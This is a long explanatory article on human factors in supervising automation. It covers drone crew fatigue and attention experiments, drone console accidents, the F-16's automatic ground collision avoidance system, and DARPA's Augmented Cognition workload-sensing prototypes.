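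More than half of the Nellis crews showed signs of a sleep disorder while already working shifts of about eight hours, so shorter shifts alone may not be enough. Shorter shifts also require more people. Controlling one aircraft around the clock for a week takes 14 twelve-hour shifts or 21 eight-hour shifts. If each crew works five shifts a week, a unit needs about three crews for twelve-hour shifts and more than four for eight-hour shifts. A unit that switches to eight-hour shifts without adding people will have to give its crews fewer days off.

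### Shorter turns and more handovers

The evidence that shorter turns help comes mainly from the US Army. In 1998 Michael Barnes and Michael Matz compared drone crews on flights of eight to ten hours with crews on three-hour flights. Thompson and colleagues report that crews on the long flights reacted more slowly at night and became worse at detecting and recognising targets, while performance on the short flights did not drop at night. The study was small, but unlike the Nellis tests it measured tasks close to the crews' actual work.

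The operators nevertheless preferred longer turns, which they thought gave them a better understanding of what was happening on the ground. They may have been right, since J. S. Kidd and R. G. Kinkade found in a 1959 experiment that air traffic controllers performed markedly worse in their first five minutes after taking over. A drone crew that takes over mid-mission has to learn which vehicle matters, who has entered the house and what the commander wants.

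Around-the-clock coverage takes three eight-hour shifts a day or eight three-hour shifts, so shorter shifts mean more handovers. If every new crew performs poorly for roughly five minutes, the total rises from about 15 minutes a day to 40. That is still less than 3 percent of the day, and crews can often choose a quiet moment to change over. A decline in performance at night, by contrast, could last for hours. But a handover would do much more harm if it led to a crash, which Tvaryanas notes has happened.

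He suggests crews should ideally change after six to ten hours, far longer than Mackworth's half hour. Warm had recommended less than four hours for continuous monitoring. Giving people short breaks while the rest of the crew stays in place could reconcile these figures, since somebody in the room would always know the situation.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Some crews face long quiet periods even when they are rested. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who ran a laboratory on people and automation at MIT, designed an experiment to see how people would handle such periods. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated drones for four hours, and the system required their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

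*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis supervised by Cummings, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Thirty people each controlled four unmanned vehicles that searched a map for targets, followed them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and the software kept each one hidden until a new hour began, so that a fast worker couldn't find them all early.

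The participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room, each with a separate mission. They could talk, eat, read or use the internet on a second screen. Cameras recorded them throughout, and the person with the best score could win a $250 gift card.

The mission required participants to be busy for an average of only 1.9 percent of the session, or about four and a half minutes. They spent 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes, working with the system. They adjusted plans and created searches that nobody had asked for. Those prompted every 30 minutes were about as busy overall as those prompted every 10 minutes, which suggests that people with too little to do find extra work.

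Hart found that busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the automation's tracking. A designer who gives a bored operator more to do should check that the added work doesn't disrupt what the machine already does well.

Researchers watched the recordings and classified each participant's attention over time as "directed" (only watching or using the system), "divided" (also doing something else, such as eating), or "distracted" (not watching the system at all). On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the session, and they paid less attention as the hours went by.

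The change in their reaction times is less clear. Cummings and colleagues write in their abstract that reaction times "generally decreased", which literally means that people became faster, as they could have with practice. But the same sentence reports a decline in attention, so they may have meant that people's responses got worse. The wording is too ambiguous to count as evidence either way.

### Does an operator have to watch all the time?

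The second-best participant scored only 1 percent below the best despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He switched between the drones and other activities, and returned often enough to help the automation when it required input. Four of the top five participants were distracted for more than a third of the time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give a higher figure for the second-best participant's distraction, about 45 percent of the time, and put the best participant's at 10 percent.

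A little arithmetic shows how switching can work. Suppose someone looks away for *a* minutes, watches for *w* minutes, and repeats this throughout the shift. If an event occurs at a random moment and stays visible until the person looks back, the average delay in noticing it is

a² / (2(a + w)) minutes.

Someone who repeatedly looks away for two minutes and then watches for four notices an event after an average of 20 seconds. If they look away for 20 minutes and watch for 40, the average delay rises to three minutes and 20 seconds, although they are distracted a third of the time in both cases. The share of time spent distracted therefore gives little indication of the risk, which depends on how long each absence lasts and how soon the event needs a response.

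In the MIT simulation, most events could wait. The vehicles moved slowly, and the system prompted people with a blinking button or a chat message when they needed to respond. Copying the second-best participant would be reckless on a real mission, where a person who walks out of a house may be gone in seconds and no prompt alerts the crew. It would also be reckless in a partly automated car, where the supervising driver may have only a second or two to act.

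Across the whole group, Hart found that people who gave the system their full attention more of the time performed better, especially at tracking targets, and the winner was hardly distracted at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show that distraction is harmless. With only 30 participants, it's easy to read too much into the habits of one successful person.

The study casts doubt on any safety plan that depends on constant attention. Participants knew they were on camera and could win a prize, yet most of them looked away for much of the session. Organisations should not assume that operators ordered to watch continuously will do so. Cummings told MIT News that the question was whether people could be made to "pay attention enough, at the right time". Designers therefore need to work out how long an operator's attention can safely lapse, then find a way to regain it before that time runs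 out.

### Chimes to bring attention back

Cummings's laboratory tried one such method. Mkrtchyan and colleagues recruited nine MIT students for two four-hour sessions with a similar simulation. In one session, the students heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones. The number of chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle, which the researchers modelled on the earlier runner-up's switching pattern. The other session had no chimes.

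The chimes made no significant difference to attention or performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. For some participants, the chimes were nuisance alarms. They said the chimes confused them, because they were already watching the screen and couldn't see why they needed an alert.

The test was also unlucky in its participants, who were far more attentive than those in the earlier experiment.

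| Share of session | Earlier experiment | Experiment with chimes |
|---|---|---|
| Directed attention | 34% | 64% |
| Distracted | 44% | 12% |

An alert can do little for people who are distracted only 12 percent of the time. The nine students received $400 each and, according to a questionnaire, were less prone to boredom than the average American. Even so, they were less attentive to the system in the second session than in the first. Several said they knew the system by then and no longer felt they had to watch it as much. Operators who do the job for years have far more time to start feeling the same way.

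Mkrtchyan and colleagues saw some promise in the results of the most distracted participant, whose attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, but his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was his first. The researchers tested all nine people for this link between chimes and attention and found it in one. Even if chimes had no effect on anybody, nine tests that each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive would have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one such link.

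The researchers suggested that a better trial would use people who struggle to stay attentive. They also considered tying the alerts to the operator's behaviour or to events in the mission. An alert that sounds only after the operator has been inactive for a while would at least spare those who are already watching. It is not publicly known whether any drone squadron has adopted timed alerts.

### Crashes, consoles and landings

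Military drones crashed often in their early years. Thompson and colleagues, citing a 2003 Pentagon study, write that drones' accident rates were "many times higher" than those of crewed aircraft. Cummings has put the difference at 16-fold. It is unclear which accident count that figure is based on, and any such ratio depends on the aircraft and years included. A high accident rate also does not show that crews were inattentive, since early drones had fewer backup systems than crewed aircraft and their equipment often failed.

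Kevin Williams, a researcher at the Federal Aviation Administration, sorted military drone accidents by cause in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004). The share that involved human factors ranged from 21 percent for the Army's Shadow to about two-thirds for the Predator. For most types of drone, equipment failures caused more accidents than people did. Williams thought many of the human errors could have been predicted by examining the controls and procedures.

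These percentages don't show that Predator crews made more mistakes per flight than Shadow crews. If a drone's engine fails often, human error will account for a small share of its accidents even if its operators are careless. A fair comparison would use human-error accidents per flight hour.

In one Predator accident, a crew transferring control between two ground stations carried out the checklist steps in the wrong order. This switched off the engine and the stabilization system, and the aircraft crashed. Critics have also complained that crews could easily confuse the engine and weapons controls on some drone consoles.

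Such confusion contributed to the crash of a Predator B, the type that the Air Force calls the Reaper, in April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was flying it near the Mexican border when the pilot's console froze, so he moved to the camera operator's console beside it. The two consoles had identical levers, but a lever that adjusted the camera in one role controlled the engine's fuel in the other. The pilot did not match the lever positions before he switched over, and the lever was in the position that cut off the fuel. The aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed his failure to follow the checklist.

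A fully alert pilot could have made the same mistake, and shorter shifts would not have prevented it. Separate levers for the engine would have removed the problem, as would software that blocked the transfer of control until the levers matched. Either would have been more dependable in an emergency than a checklist.

The Air Force also changed how it trained drone pilots. At the time of the Nellis study, it required them to have flown other aircraft first. That experience did not guarantee skill with the Predator. Only one pilot in the study passed the simulator manoeuvre, though fatigue might have contributed. Around 2010 the Air Force set up a separate course for pilots going straight to drones, largely because it needed more pilots than the old route could supply. The change helped with staffing, but none of the fatigue studies tested whether it made crews better at monitoring.

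Automatic take-off and landing removed one of the hardest tasks. Tvaryanas describes how some smaller drones relied on an "external pilot", who stood near the runway and flew the aircraft by eye. When a drone flies toward the external pilot, left and right are reversed. The Army's Hunter needed an external pilot, but its newer Shadow could land itself. The Army later chose automatic take-off and landing for the Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. Air Force pilots had landed the Predator by hand using a camera in its nose, but the Air Force eventually added automatic take-off and landing to the Reaper.

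Automatic landing spares the pilot from controlling airspeed by hand close to the ground, the skill that deteriorated most over a shift at Nellis. It does not help a sensor operator who is struggling to watch a house at four in the morning.

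## Automatic ground collision avoidance: acting when the pilot does not

The US Air Force tried to keep its drone crews rested and alert. To stop fighter pilots from flying into the ground, it uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft for a few seconds when a crash is imminent, then returns control to the pilot. The system does not try to keep the pilot attentive.

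*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. The pilot was unconscious and could not respond to either. At about the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

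### Why warnings and training were not enough

The Air Force uses the term "controlled flight into terrain" for accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually unaware of the danger or aware of it too late to avoid it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that these accidents accounted for a quarter of the fighters the Air Force had lost over 40 years and killed more of its fighter pilots than any other kind of accident.

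The Air Force first tried several warning systems on the F-16. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when an alert pilot already plans to pull up. Pilots learned to ignore these nuisance alarms, much as the operator on USS Stark silenced his. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, focused on another task, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training also didn't prevent ground collisions, and pilots' experience didn't predict who would have one.

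With Auto GCAS, the pilot flies and the computer monitors, which reverses the usual roles in supervisory control. The computer has no vigilance decrement, so it checks the last minute of a flight as thoroughly as the first.

### How the system decides

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It estimates the aircraft's position, speed and orientation from satellite navigation and onboard sensors.
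2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. It scans a digital map of ground elevations ahead of the aircraft. The scanned area is normally fan-shaped, but it bends into a turn and becomes an octagon in a steep dive, when the pilot could pull out in any direction. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple side view of the terrain.
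4. It lays the predicted recovery path over that side view, with a safety buffer. If the two touch, it starts the recovery.

The second step allows the system to wait. A jet diving at a practice target is on course to hit the ground, and a system that checked only the jet's current course would keep interrupting the pilot. Auto GCAS does nothing as long as the recovery path clears the terrain. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance.

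To recover an F-16, the system always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. Pilots learn much the same maneuver. The system ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Its commands can cancel the pilot's inputs, which could matter if an unconscious pilot is leaning on the stick. But a conscious pilot can interrupt the recovery, start one manually, or switch the system off. The system also has a normal setting and one with smaller buffers for flying close to the ground, which gives less protection.

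### A worked example

Suppose an F-16 is 5,000 feet above flat ground and diving at a constant speed. Assume it takes one second to roll upright, during which it continues along the same line, and then pulls up in a circular arc. Gravity works against a 5 g pull-up, so take the net upward acceleration as 4 g. The height needed to recover is then

V sin(γ) × t + V² (1 − cos γ) / 4g,

where V is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive below the horizontal, t is the time needed to roll upright, and g is 32.2 feet per second squared. The first term is the height lost during the roll and the second is the height lost during the pull-up.

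| | 45° dive at 400 knots | 60° dive at 500 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Descent per second | 477 ft | 731 ft |
| Time to impact from 5,000 ft | 10.5 s | 6.8 s |
| Height lost during the roll | 477 ft | 731 ft |
| Height lost during the pull-up | 1,037 ft | 2,765 ft |
| Lowest height at which recovery works | 1,514 ft | 3,496 ft |
| Time left before recovery must begin | 7.3 s | 2.1 s |

In the shallower dive, the system can wait another seven seconds before intervening. In the steeper, faster dive, it has to intervene after about two seconds, although impact is still almost seven seconds away. A warning set at any fixed altitude would suit one of these dives badly.

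The comparison must use heights because times can mislead. At 1,514 feet in the first dive, the aircraft would hit the ground in 3.2 seconds if the dive continued unchanged. Recovery takes about 5.1 seconds, but the aircraft survives because it descends more slowly as it levels out. A real system also has to allow for rising ground, changes in speed, map errors and the extra time needed to roll upright if the aircraft is upside down.

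### Why avoiding collisions comes third

The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because each of the first two rules deals with a way the system could make things worse.

The first rule matters most when equipment fails. If a faulty sensor indicated that an upright jet was upside down, the automatic recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and stays inactive if any of it has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and in some other conditions where a sudden pull-up would be dangerous.

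The second rule keeps pilots from turning the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic recovery with no collision coming, would probably make pilots turn it off. If the danger is the same on every flight, a system that can prevent 98 percent of these crashes would prevent only 49 percent if it annoyed pilots so much that they used it on half their flights. A more cautious system that can prevent only 90 percent, but stays on for 95 percent of flights, would prevent about 86 percent. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version for other aircraft, adds that needless fly-ups could distract or disorient a pilot.

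To find out how late the system should act, engineers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot triggered a recovery at the limit of what felt comfortable, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The engineers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and did not count an activation as a nuisance if less time than that remained.

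In the 45-degree dive above, this means the system should act between 1,514 and about 2,230 feet. Above that range it may interrupt a pilot who is about to pull up, and below it the jet will hit the ground. Waiting also provides indirect evidence of the pilot's condition, because a pilot who is still diving at 2,000 feet, after other pilots would have pulled up, is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond. In signal detection terms, this stronger evidence lets the system have few false alarms without missing many emergencies.

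The ranking nearly reverses the logic of Patriot's automatic mode, which fired unless somebody stopped it. In uncertain cases, Auto GCAS does nothing, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in a jet without it.

### The record since 2014

Engineers built the first version in the mid-1980s to protect a research F-16. Its radar measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it couldn't detect a mountain ahead. They switched to digital maps in 1992 and demonstrated the system on a standard F-16 in 1998, but the new hardware it needed was too expensive. By 2005 the Air Force had upgraded much of that hardware for other reasons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, serious work on an operational version began in 2007, after a Pentagon directive to tackle the leading causes of accidents.

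The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s in autumn 2014. According to Asia Times, it started installing the system on the F-35A in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule, and 92 percent of its F-35As had the software by July 2020. Work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version was continuing in April 2026, according to an Air Force photo caption in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026).

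The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which led the development, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That is the highest official count, but it comes from an undated AFRL document, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

Whether an activation counts as a save is partly a matter of judgment, because nobody can know that the pilot would not have recovered. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) reports that the system activated automatically in three F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considered only one definite. The F-16 figures are more believable than those for most safety devices because the system activated so late that the pilot usually had less than two seconds left to recover without help.

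AFRL also states that three-quarters of F-16 deaths involve controlled flight into terrain and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The number of saves isn't enough to confirm this estimate, because one would also need to know how often jets with the system still hit the ground.

According to the FAA project, F-16s have had no such accident since the system was installed, but this can be true only of jets in which it was working. On 8 December 2020 an F-16C crashed at night in Michigan, killing the pilot, Captain Durwood Jones. He had lost satellite navigation shortly after take-off and was realigning his navigation system in flight when he entered cloud. Air Combat Command (2021) investigated the crash, blamed it on his failure to recover from spatial disorientation, and described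 it as controlled flight into terrain.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this kind of accident. The jet may not have had it, since Jones's unit flew older F-16s that, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, were not due to receive the system until 2020. In that case, the remedy would be faster installation. If the jet did have the system, the loss of navigation data could have kept it inactive under the first rule, and the remedy would be a backup source of position.

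The system was not designed to prevent other kinds of crashes. In December 2025 the engine of an F-16 from the Air Force's Thunderbirds display team failed at low altitude over California, and the pilot ejected with minor injuries. Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026) attributes the failure to misaligned engine parts. An automatic pull-up needs speed or thrust, so it could not have kept that jet in the air for long.

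### Did pilots trust it?

Pilots strongly resisted Auto GCAS at first, even though it could save their lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators. Pilots need to trust a system more if it takes the controls a few hundred feet above a mountain than if it only sounds a warning, because a mistake could kill them.

AFRL researchers and colleagues at NASA and California State University, Northridge, began by studying the test pilots who flew the system during development. Koltai, Ho and colleagues present this work as a case study in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Lyons, Ho and colleagues also examined test pilots' trust, and linked it partly to the chance to verify the system's reliability. Hobbs and colleagues, summarising this research, report that pilots liked the familiar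 recovery manoeuvre and the ability to switch the system off, and that knowing it was 98 percent reliable also increased their trust.

Test pilots are an unusual sample because they can question the engineers and watch the system work in hundreds of deliberate dives, whereas a squadron pilot may never experience an activation. The researchers therefore turned to operational pilots, and in 2016 Lyons and colleagues published an online survey of 142 of them. In the survey, trust was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations in which they used it.

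Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted the system but were somewhat sceptical of it, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware. Their trust came partly from its performance, including the lives it had saved.

This suggests that real saves increased trust, but the evidence is pilots' own explanations of their opinions. None of these studies appears to have measured the same pilots' trust before and after a save. Pilots were also gaining experience with the system over the same period, and each flight without a false fly-up could have reassured them.

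### Could pilots come to rely on it?

A pilot who expects the system to prevent a crash might fly lower, or look away from the ground for longer. The F-16's head-up display shows symbols that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches, and interviews by Ho and colleagues suggested that this cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot could use it to judge how much longer to continue a dive. The pilots also said that an activation didn't harm a colleague's reputation, so embarrassment may discourage reliance less than expected.

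The risk is probably smaller than with a system that does the whole job, because Auto GCAS does none of the pilot's routine work and so leaves less room for automation complacency. The pilot still has to fly the aircraft and avoid the ground, which keeps those skills in use. A pilot who relied on the system would also have to accept a violent pull-up at a moment most pilots find uncomfortably late, and would lose the attack or manoeuvre they were carrying out.

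These arguments are based on the system's design, and there is little direct evidence. Auto GCAS records every activation, so the Air Force could check whether activations per flight hour have risen as pilots have become used to it. A rise would not prove that pilots rely on the system, since squadrons might be doing more low-level training, but comparing similar training flights would help rule that out. It is not publicly known whether the Air Force has made such a comparison.

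### Why a road is harder than a mountain

Automatic collision avoidance systems must distinguish a vehicle that is safe from one that merely has not crashed yet. A state is safe only if some available action will keep the vehicle out of danger from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Auto GCAS can check for such an action fairly easily because the ground stays still, engineers have mapped it in advance, and a climb almost always leads to safety.

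The test becomes harder as the number of possible manoeuvres grows. Slower aircraft can't always climb fast enough to clear a ridge, so the FAA project's version evaluates at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. A related system for avoiding other fighters evaluates nine. When an aircraft is at risk of hitting both the ground and another aircraft, the software has to avoid both. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can combine the two systems to handle such conflicts, but that doing so greatly increases cost and development time.

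A road presents many such conflicts. Pedestrians, cyclists and other cars don't appear on a map, and they may change direction after the software has predicted their paths. Braking can cause a collision from behind, and swerving can put the car in front of a lorry. Cars have an advantage over fighters because they can stop, but stopping is unsafe in some places, such as the middle lane of a motorway.

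Acting late is also less useful on a road. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour toward a stationary obstacle needs about 205 feet to stop if it brakes at 0.8 g. A driver who plans to steer around the obstacle, moving six feet sideways at 0.5 g, can wait until it is about 125 feet away. A system that brakes at 205 feet will therefore sometimes interrupt an attentive driver who was going to steer around the obstacle in time, but if the system waits until 125 feet, the car will still hit the obstacle at about 44 miles an hour.

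The F-16's designers found a period when an attentive pilot would already have acted but an automatic recovery would still work. At motorway speeds, a car that can only brake may have no such period. Automatic emergency braking and Toyota's Guardian also leave the driving to a person and intervene in an emergency. Their designers therefore have to accept more unnecessary interventions, settle for making some crashes less severe instead of preventing them, or add steering.

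Gentler interventions might reduce the annoyance. Some newer methods change the person's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching abruptly to a fixed recovery. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flying one such method on the VISTA, a modified F-16 used for research. A car could similarly add a little steering when the driver drifts out of lane. But a small, early correction leaves the software less time to detect whether the driver is asleep or has a reason for the manoeuvre, and the software must still determine which direction is safe.

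## Augmented Cognition: sensing the operator's state and adjusting the task

Auto GCAS gauges a pilot's condition only indirectly, from how long the pilot lets a dive continue. Other researchers have tried to measure the operator's condition directly and change the task before anything goes wrong.

Augmented Cognition systems use a closed loop. Sensors record signals such as brain activity, heart rate or gaze, and software uses them to classify the operator's state, for example as overloaded or not. The system then changes the display, the pace of the work or the amount that automation does. It keeps measuring, so it can reverse the change later. The chimes in the MIT drone study were not a closed loop, because they followed a fixed cycle whether or not anyone was watching.

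In adaptive automation, the system changes how much of the work it automates. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as harmful as too much.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known early result needed no sensors. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave participants three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task, managed fuel, and watched for failures in the automation that handled the engines.

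In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, people took over only if they had monitored the automation poorly up to that point. Control groups left the engines to the automation throughout.

All the groups detected failures poorly during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. They then used the automation for only about 40 more minutes, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last during an eight-hour shift.

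It is also unclear why manual control helped. Doing the task may have reminded people what a faulty reading looked like, or it may only have interrupted the monotony, in which case a short break might work as well. If the reminder mattered, operators would need to do the actual task, which is impossible when the automation does something too fast for a person, such as intercepting a ballistic missile.

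Outside a laboratory, basing the handover on performance would probably require artificial failures to measure how well the operator is monitoring, like the injected targets on a sonar display. A fixed schedule doesn't require this measurement, and it also improved monitoring in this experiment. A system that relies on brain sensors should therefore have to outperform a fixed schedule that occasionally gives the operator ten minutes of work.

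### DARPA's four prototypes

In the early 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, began a much more elaborate effort. Its official name was Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress, but most people called it Augmented Cognition. Aviation Today's *Empathetic Avionics* (2005) lists ways to respond to an overloaded operator, including simplifying the display, rescheduling tasks, replacing visual information with sound, and even releasing chaff.

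In the first phase, which ended in 2003, 11 research groups provided 20 measures of mental state for a test on a simulated warship task. In the second phase, four companies built complete closed-loop systems. The teams used several sensors, including electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) reports the results of the second phase.

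| Team and task | Main sensors | What the system changed | People tested | Claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell: simulated infantry patrol | Heart, pupils, skin | A belt vibrated in the direction the soldier should walk | 13 | 380% in ambushes avoided |
| Honeywell: messages during the patrol | EEG | Urgent messages stood out; others waited | 13 | 100% in messages understood |
| DaimlerChrysler: driving on German highways | EEG, seat posture, vehicle data | Messages switched between sight and sound, or waited | 5 | 108% for spoken commands, 72% for visual ones |
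| Lockheed Martin: redirecting cruise missiles in flight | EEG, pupils, heart, skin | Less urgent alerts waited | 12 or 15 | 642% in the retargeting score |
| Boeing: one person controlling 12 combat drones | EEG, pupils, heart | A simpler map, sounds and markers for urgent tasks | 3 | 241% in bombs on target |

These percentages are hard to interpret. Morrison and colleagues equate a 100 percent improvement with a doubling, but describe 241 percent as an increase of nearly two and a half times, when it should mean that the score became about 3.4 times as high. Gains also look larger when the starting score is low. For example, someone who avoids one ambush without help and five with it has improved by 400 percent.

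Boeing's result comes from three people. Its statistical test used six pairs of scores, apparently two from each person, but treated all six as independent. With one comparison per person, all three would improve by chance one time in eight, far more often than the usual standard of one in twenty allows.

### Did the sensors produce the gains?

The teams compared people's performance with the whole system on and off. A vibrating belt that points toward the objective would probably help most people find their way, even without a computer measuring their heart rate first. In Honeywell's test, the belt also stayed on for the rest of the navigation task once the sensors triggered it. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that in several cases they could not tell whether the gains came from responding to the operator's mental state or from better automation and displays.

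To find out, the teams could have added a condition in which the help was always on and another in which it came on at random, for the same total time as when the sensors controlled it. If the sensors were useful, people should have done best with the sensor-controlled help.

Morrison and colleagues reasonably warn that keeping the belt switched on all the time would leave soldiers with a poorer understanding of their surroundings, much as drivers who always follow navigation instructions may not learn the route. But a soldier could turn the belt on with a switch, which would be far cheaper than measuring the soldier's pupils.

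The teams that had studied the operator's job most thoroughly tended to build the most successful systems. This also suggests that much of the benefit came from understanding which decisions were hard and designing a better display for them.

The programme also concentrated on people with too much to do, although its stated aims included detecting when they had too little. It is therefore more relevant to the crew of USS Vincennes than to a Predator crew watching a quiet house. Lockheed Martin's team first worked on Aegis and switched to cruise missiles partway through the second phase. On Vincennes, a system that delayed less urgent messages could have cleared the crowded voice circuit. But unless it recognised that a report of the airliner climbing was urgent, it might have delayed the message the captain most needed.

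### Why the equipment was hard to field

Preparing the sensors took about an hour per person in all four teams. Calibration took another 10 to 45 minutes for each test run, and sometimes the researchers had to repeat it for several measures. The electrodes needed good contact with the skin, which was hard to maintain, and the operator's head and body had limited space for all the equipment.

The signals also varied from person to person. For about one participant in five, the relevant brain activity fell outside the frequency range that the researchers had preset. Even the same person's signals seemed to drift after 40 minutes to three hours. Recalibrating each time would mean two to 11 recalibrations in an eight-hour shift.

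*An Evaluation of Real-time Cognitive State Classification in a Harsh Operational Environment* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2007) cites studies in which EEG could indicate alertness and working memory load, but it also lists noise and changes in the signal over time as obstacles. A soldier who runs, talks and clenches their jaw produces far more electrical noise than a student sitting still.

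Operators could also find the system's behaviour confusing. The conditions that turned the help on usually differed from those that turned it off, and a failed sensor could change what the system did. If a display rearranges itself for no apparent reason, the operator has to work out what happened when they are presumably already overloaded. This resembles mode confusion, except that the operator cannot see what triggers the mode change.

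Software that is accurate in an experiment could still make many such changes unnecessarily during normal work. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time, both when an operator is overloaded and when they are not. If the operator is overloaded for half of the experiment, nine out of ten changes will be appropriate. But if they are overloaded for only 5 percent of a normal shift, about two-thirds of the changes will be unnecessary.

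Crew reductions would make these faults more serious. One of DARPA's goals was for one person to do the work of three. That person may depend on the sensors to keep up, while an operator who only gets some extra help can cope if a sensor fails.

Besides the technical problems, Boeing's system lost its intended use in 2006, when the Pentagon ended the joint combat-drone programme it was designed for. Research continued elsewhere. Lockheed Martin (2006) announced $650,000 from DARPA for a fourth phase. The Army also carried on some of the work, and SIGNAL Magazine reports that it found applications far from the researchers' original ideas. It is not publicly known whether any armed service has routinely used a system that monitors brain activity and adjusts the operator's task.

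### The DaimlerChrysler road tests

DaimlerChrysler's project linked this military programme directly to research on ordinary cars. The company designed its system for drivers of a future Marine Corps armoured vehicle but tested it in a Mercedes S-Class on public highways around Stuttgart.

The five participants were male DaimlerChrysler test drivers. Each drove for two hours with the system and two hours without it. While driving, they had to respond to spoken or visual commands, and sometimes also listen to a briefing, do mental arithmetic or carry out a particular manoeuvre. The system gave commands by voice when a manoeuvre required the driver's visual attention, and delayed commands when the driver was already listening or calculating.

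Morrison and colleagues state in their abstract that DaimlerChrysler met all its performance goals, but their own figures contradict this. Performance on visual commands improved by 72 percent against a target of 100 percent, and working memory improved by 103 percent against a listed target of 500 percent. Morrison and colleagues reasonably point out that driving leaves little visual attention to spare. The gains were in how quickly and accurately drivers handled the commands, so they are not evidence of safer driving.

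Some of the same partners ran a larger study, which Kohlmorgen, Dornhege and colleagues reported in *Improving Human Performance in a Real Operating Environment through Real-Time Mental Workload Detection* (2007). They tested 12 men and five women aged 20 to 32. A DARPA grant partly supported the team's four DaimlerChrysler researchers.

The participants drove at about 100 kilometres an hour on the B10 highway in normal daytime traffic. Every 7.5 seconds, the car played the German word for "left" or "right", and they pressed a button on the matching index finger as quickly as possible. This task represented the car's warnings and messages.

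In alternating two-minute periods, they also had a harder task. In one version, they silently counted down in steps of 27 from a number between 800 and 999. In the other, they listened to a man reading from a book while a woman read the news, then answered questions about the book.

The researchers recorded EEG from 32 electrodes while each driver completed the first session. During a break of about half an hour, the software selected the electrodes, frequencies and thresholds that best separated that driver's busy periods from the easier ones. In the second session, the software continuously classified the driver's workload and stopped playing the words whenever it classified the workload as high.

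The software was more than 70 percent accurate for eight of the 17 drivers in the listening task and for 11 in the counting task. Guessing would have been 50 percent accurate. Accuracy was over 90 percent in both tasks for the best driver, but little better than guessing for some others. No single pattern of brain activity indicated heavy workload in every driver. In earlier studies, a brain rhythm known as alpha usually weakened under heavy workload, but in 12 of these drivers it grew stronger over at least part of the scalp.

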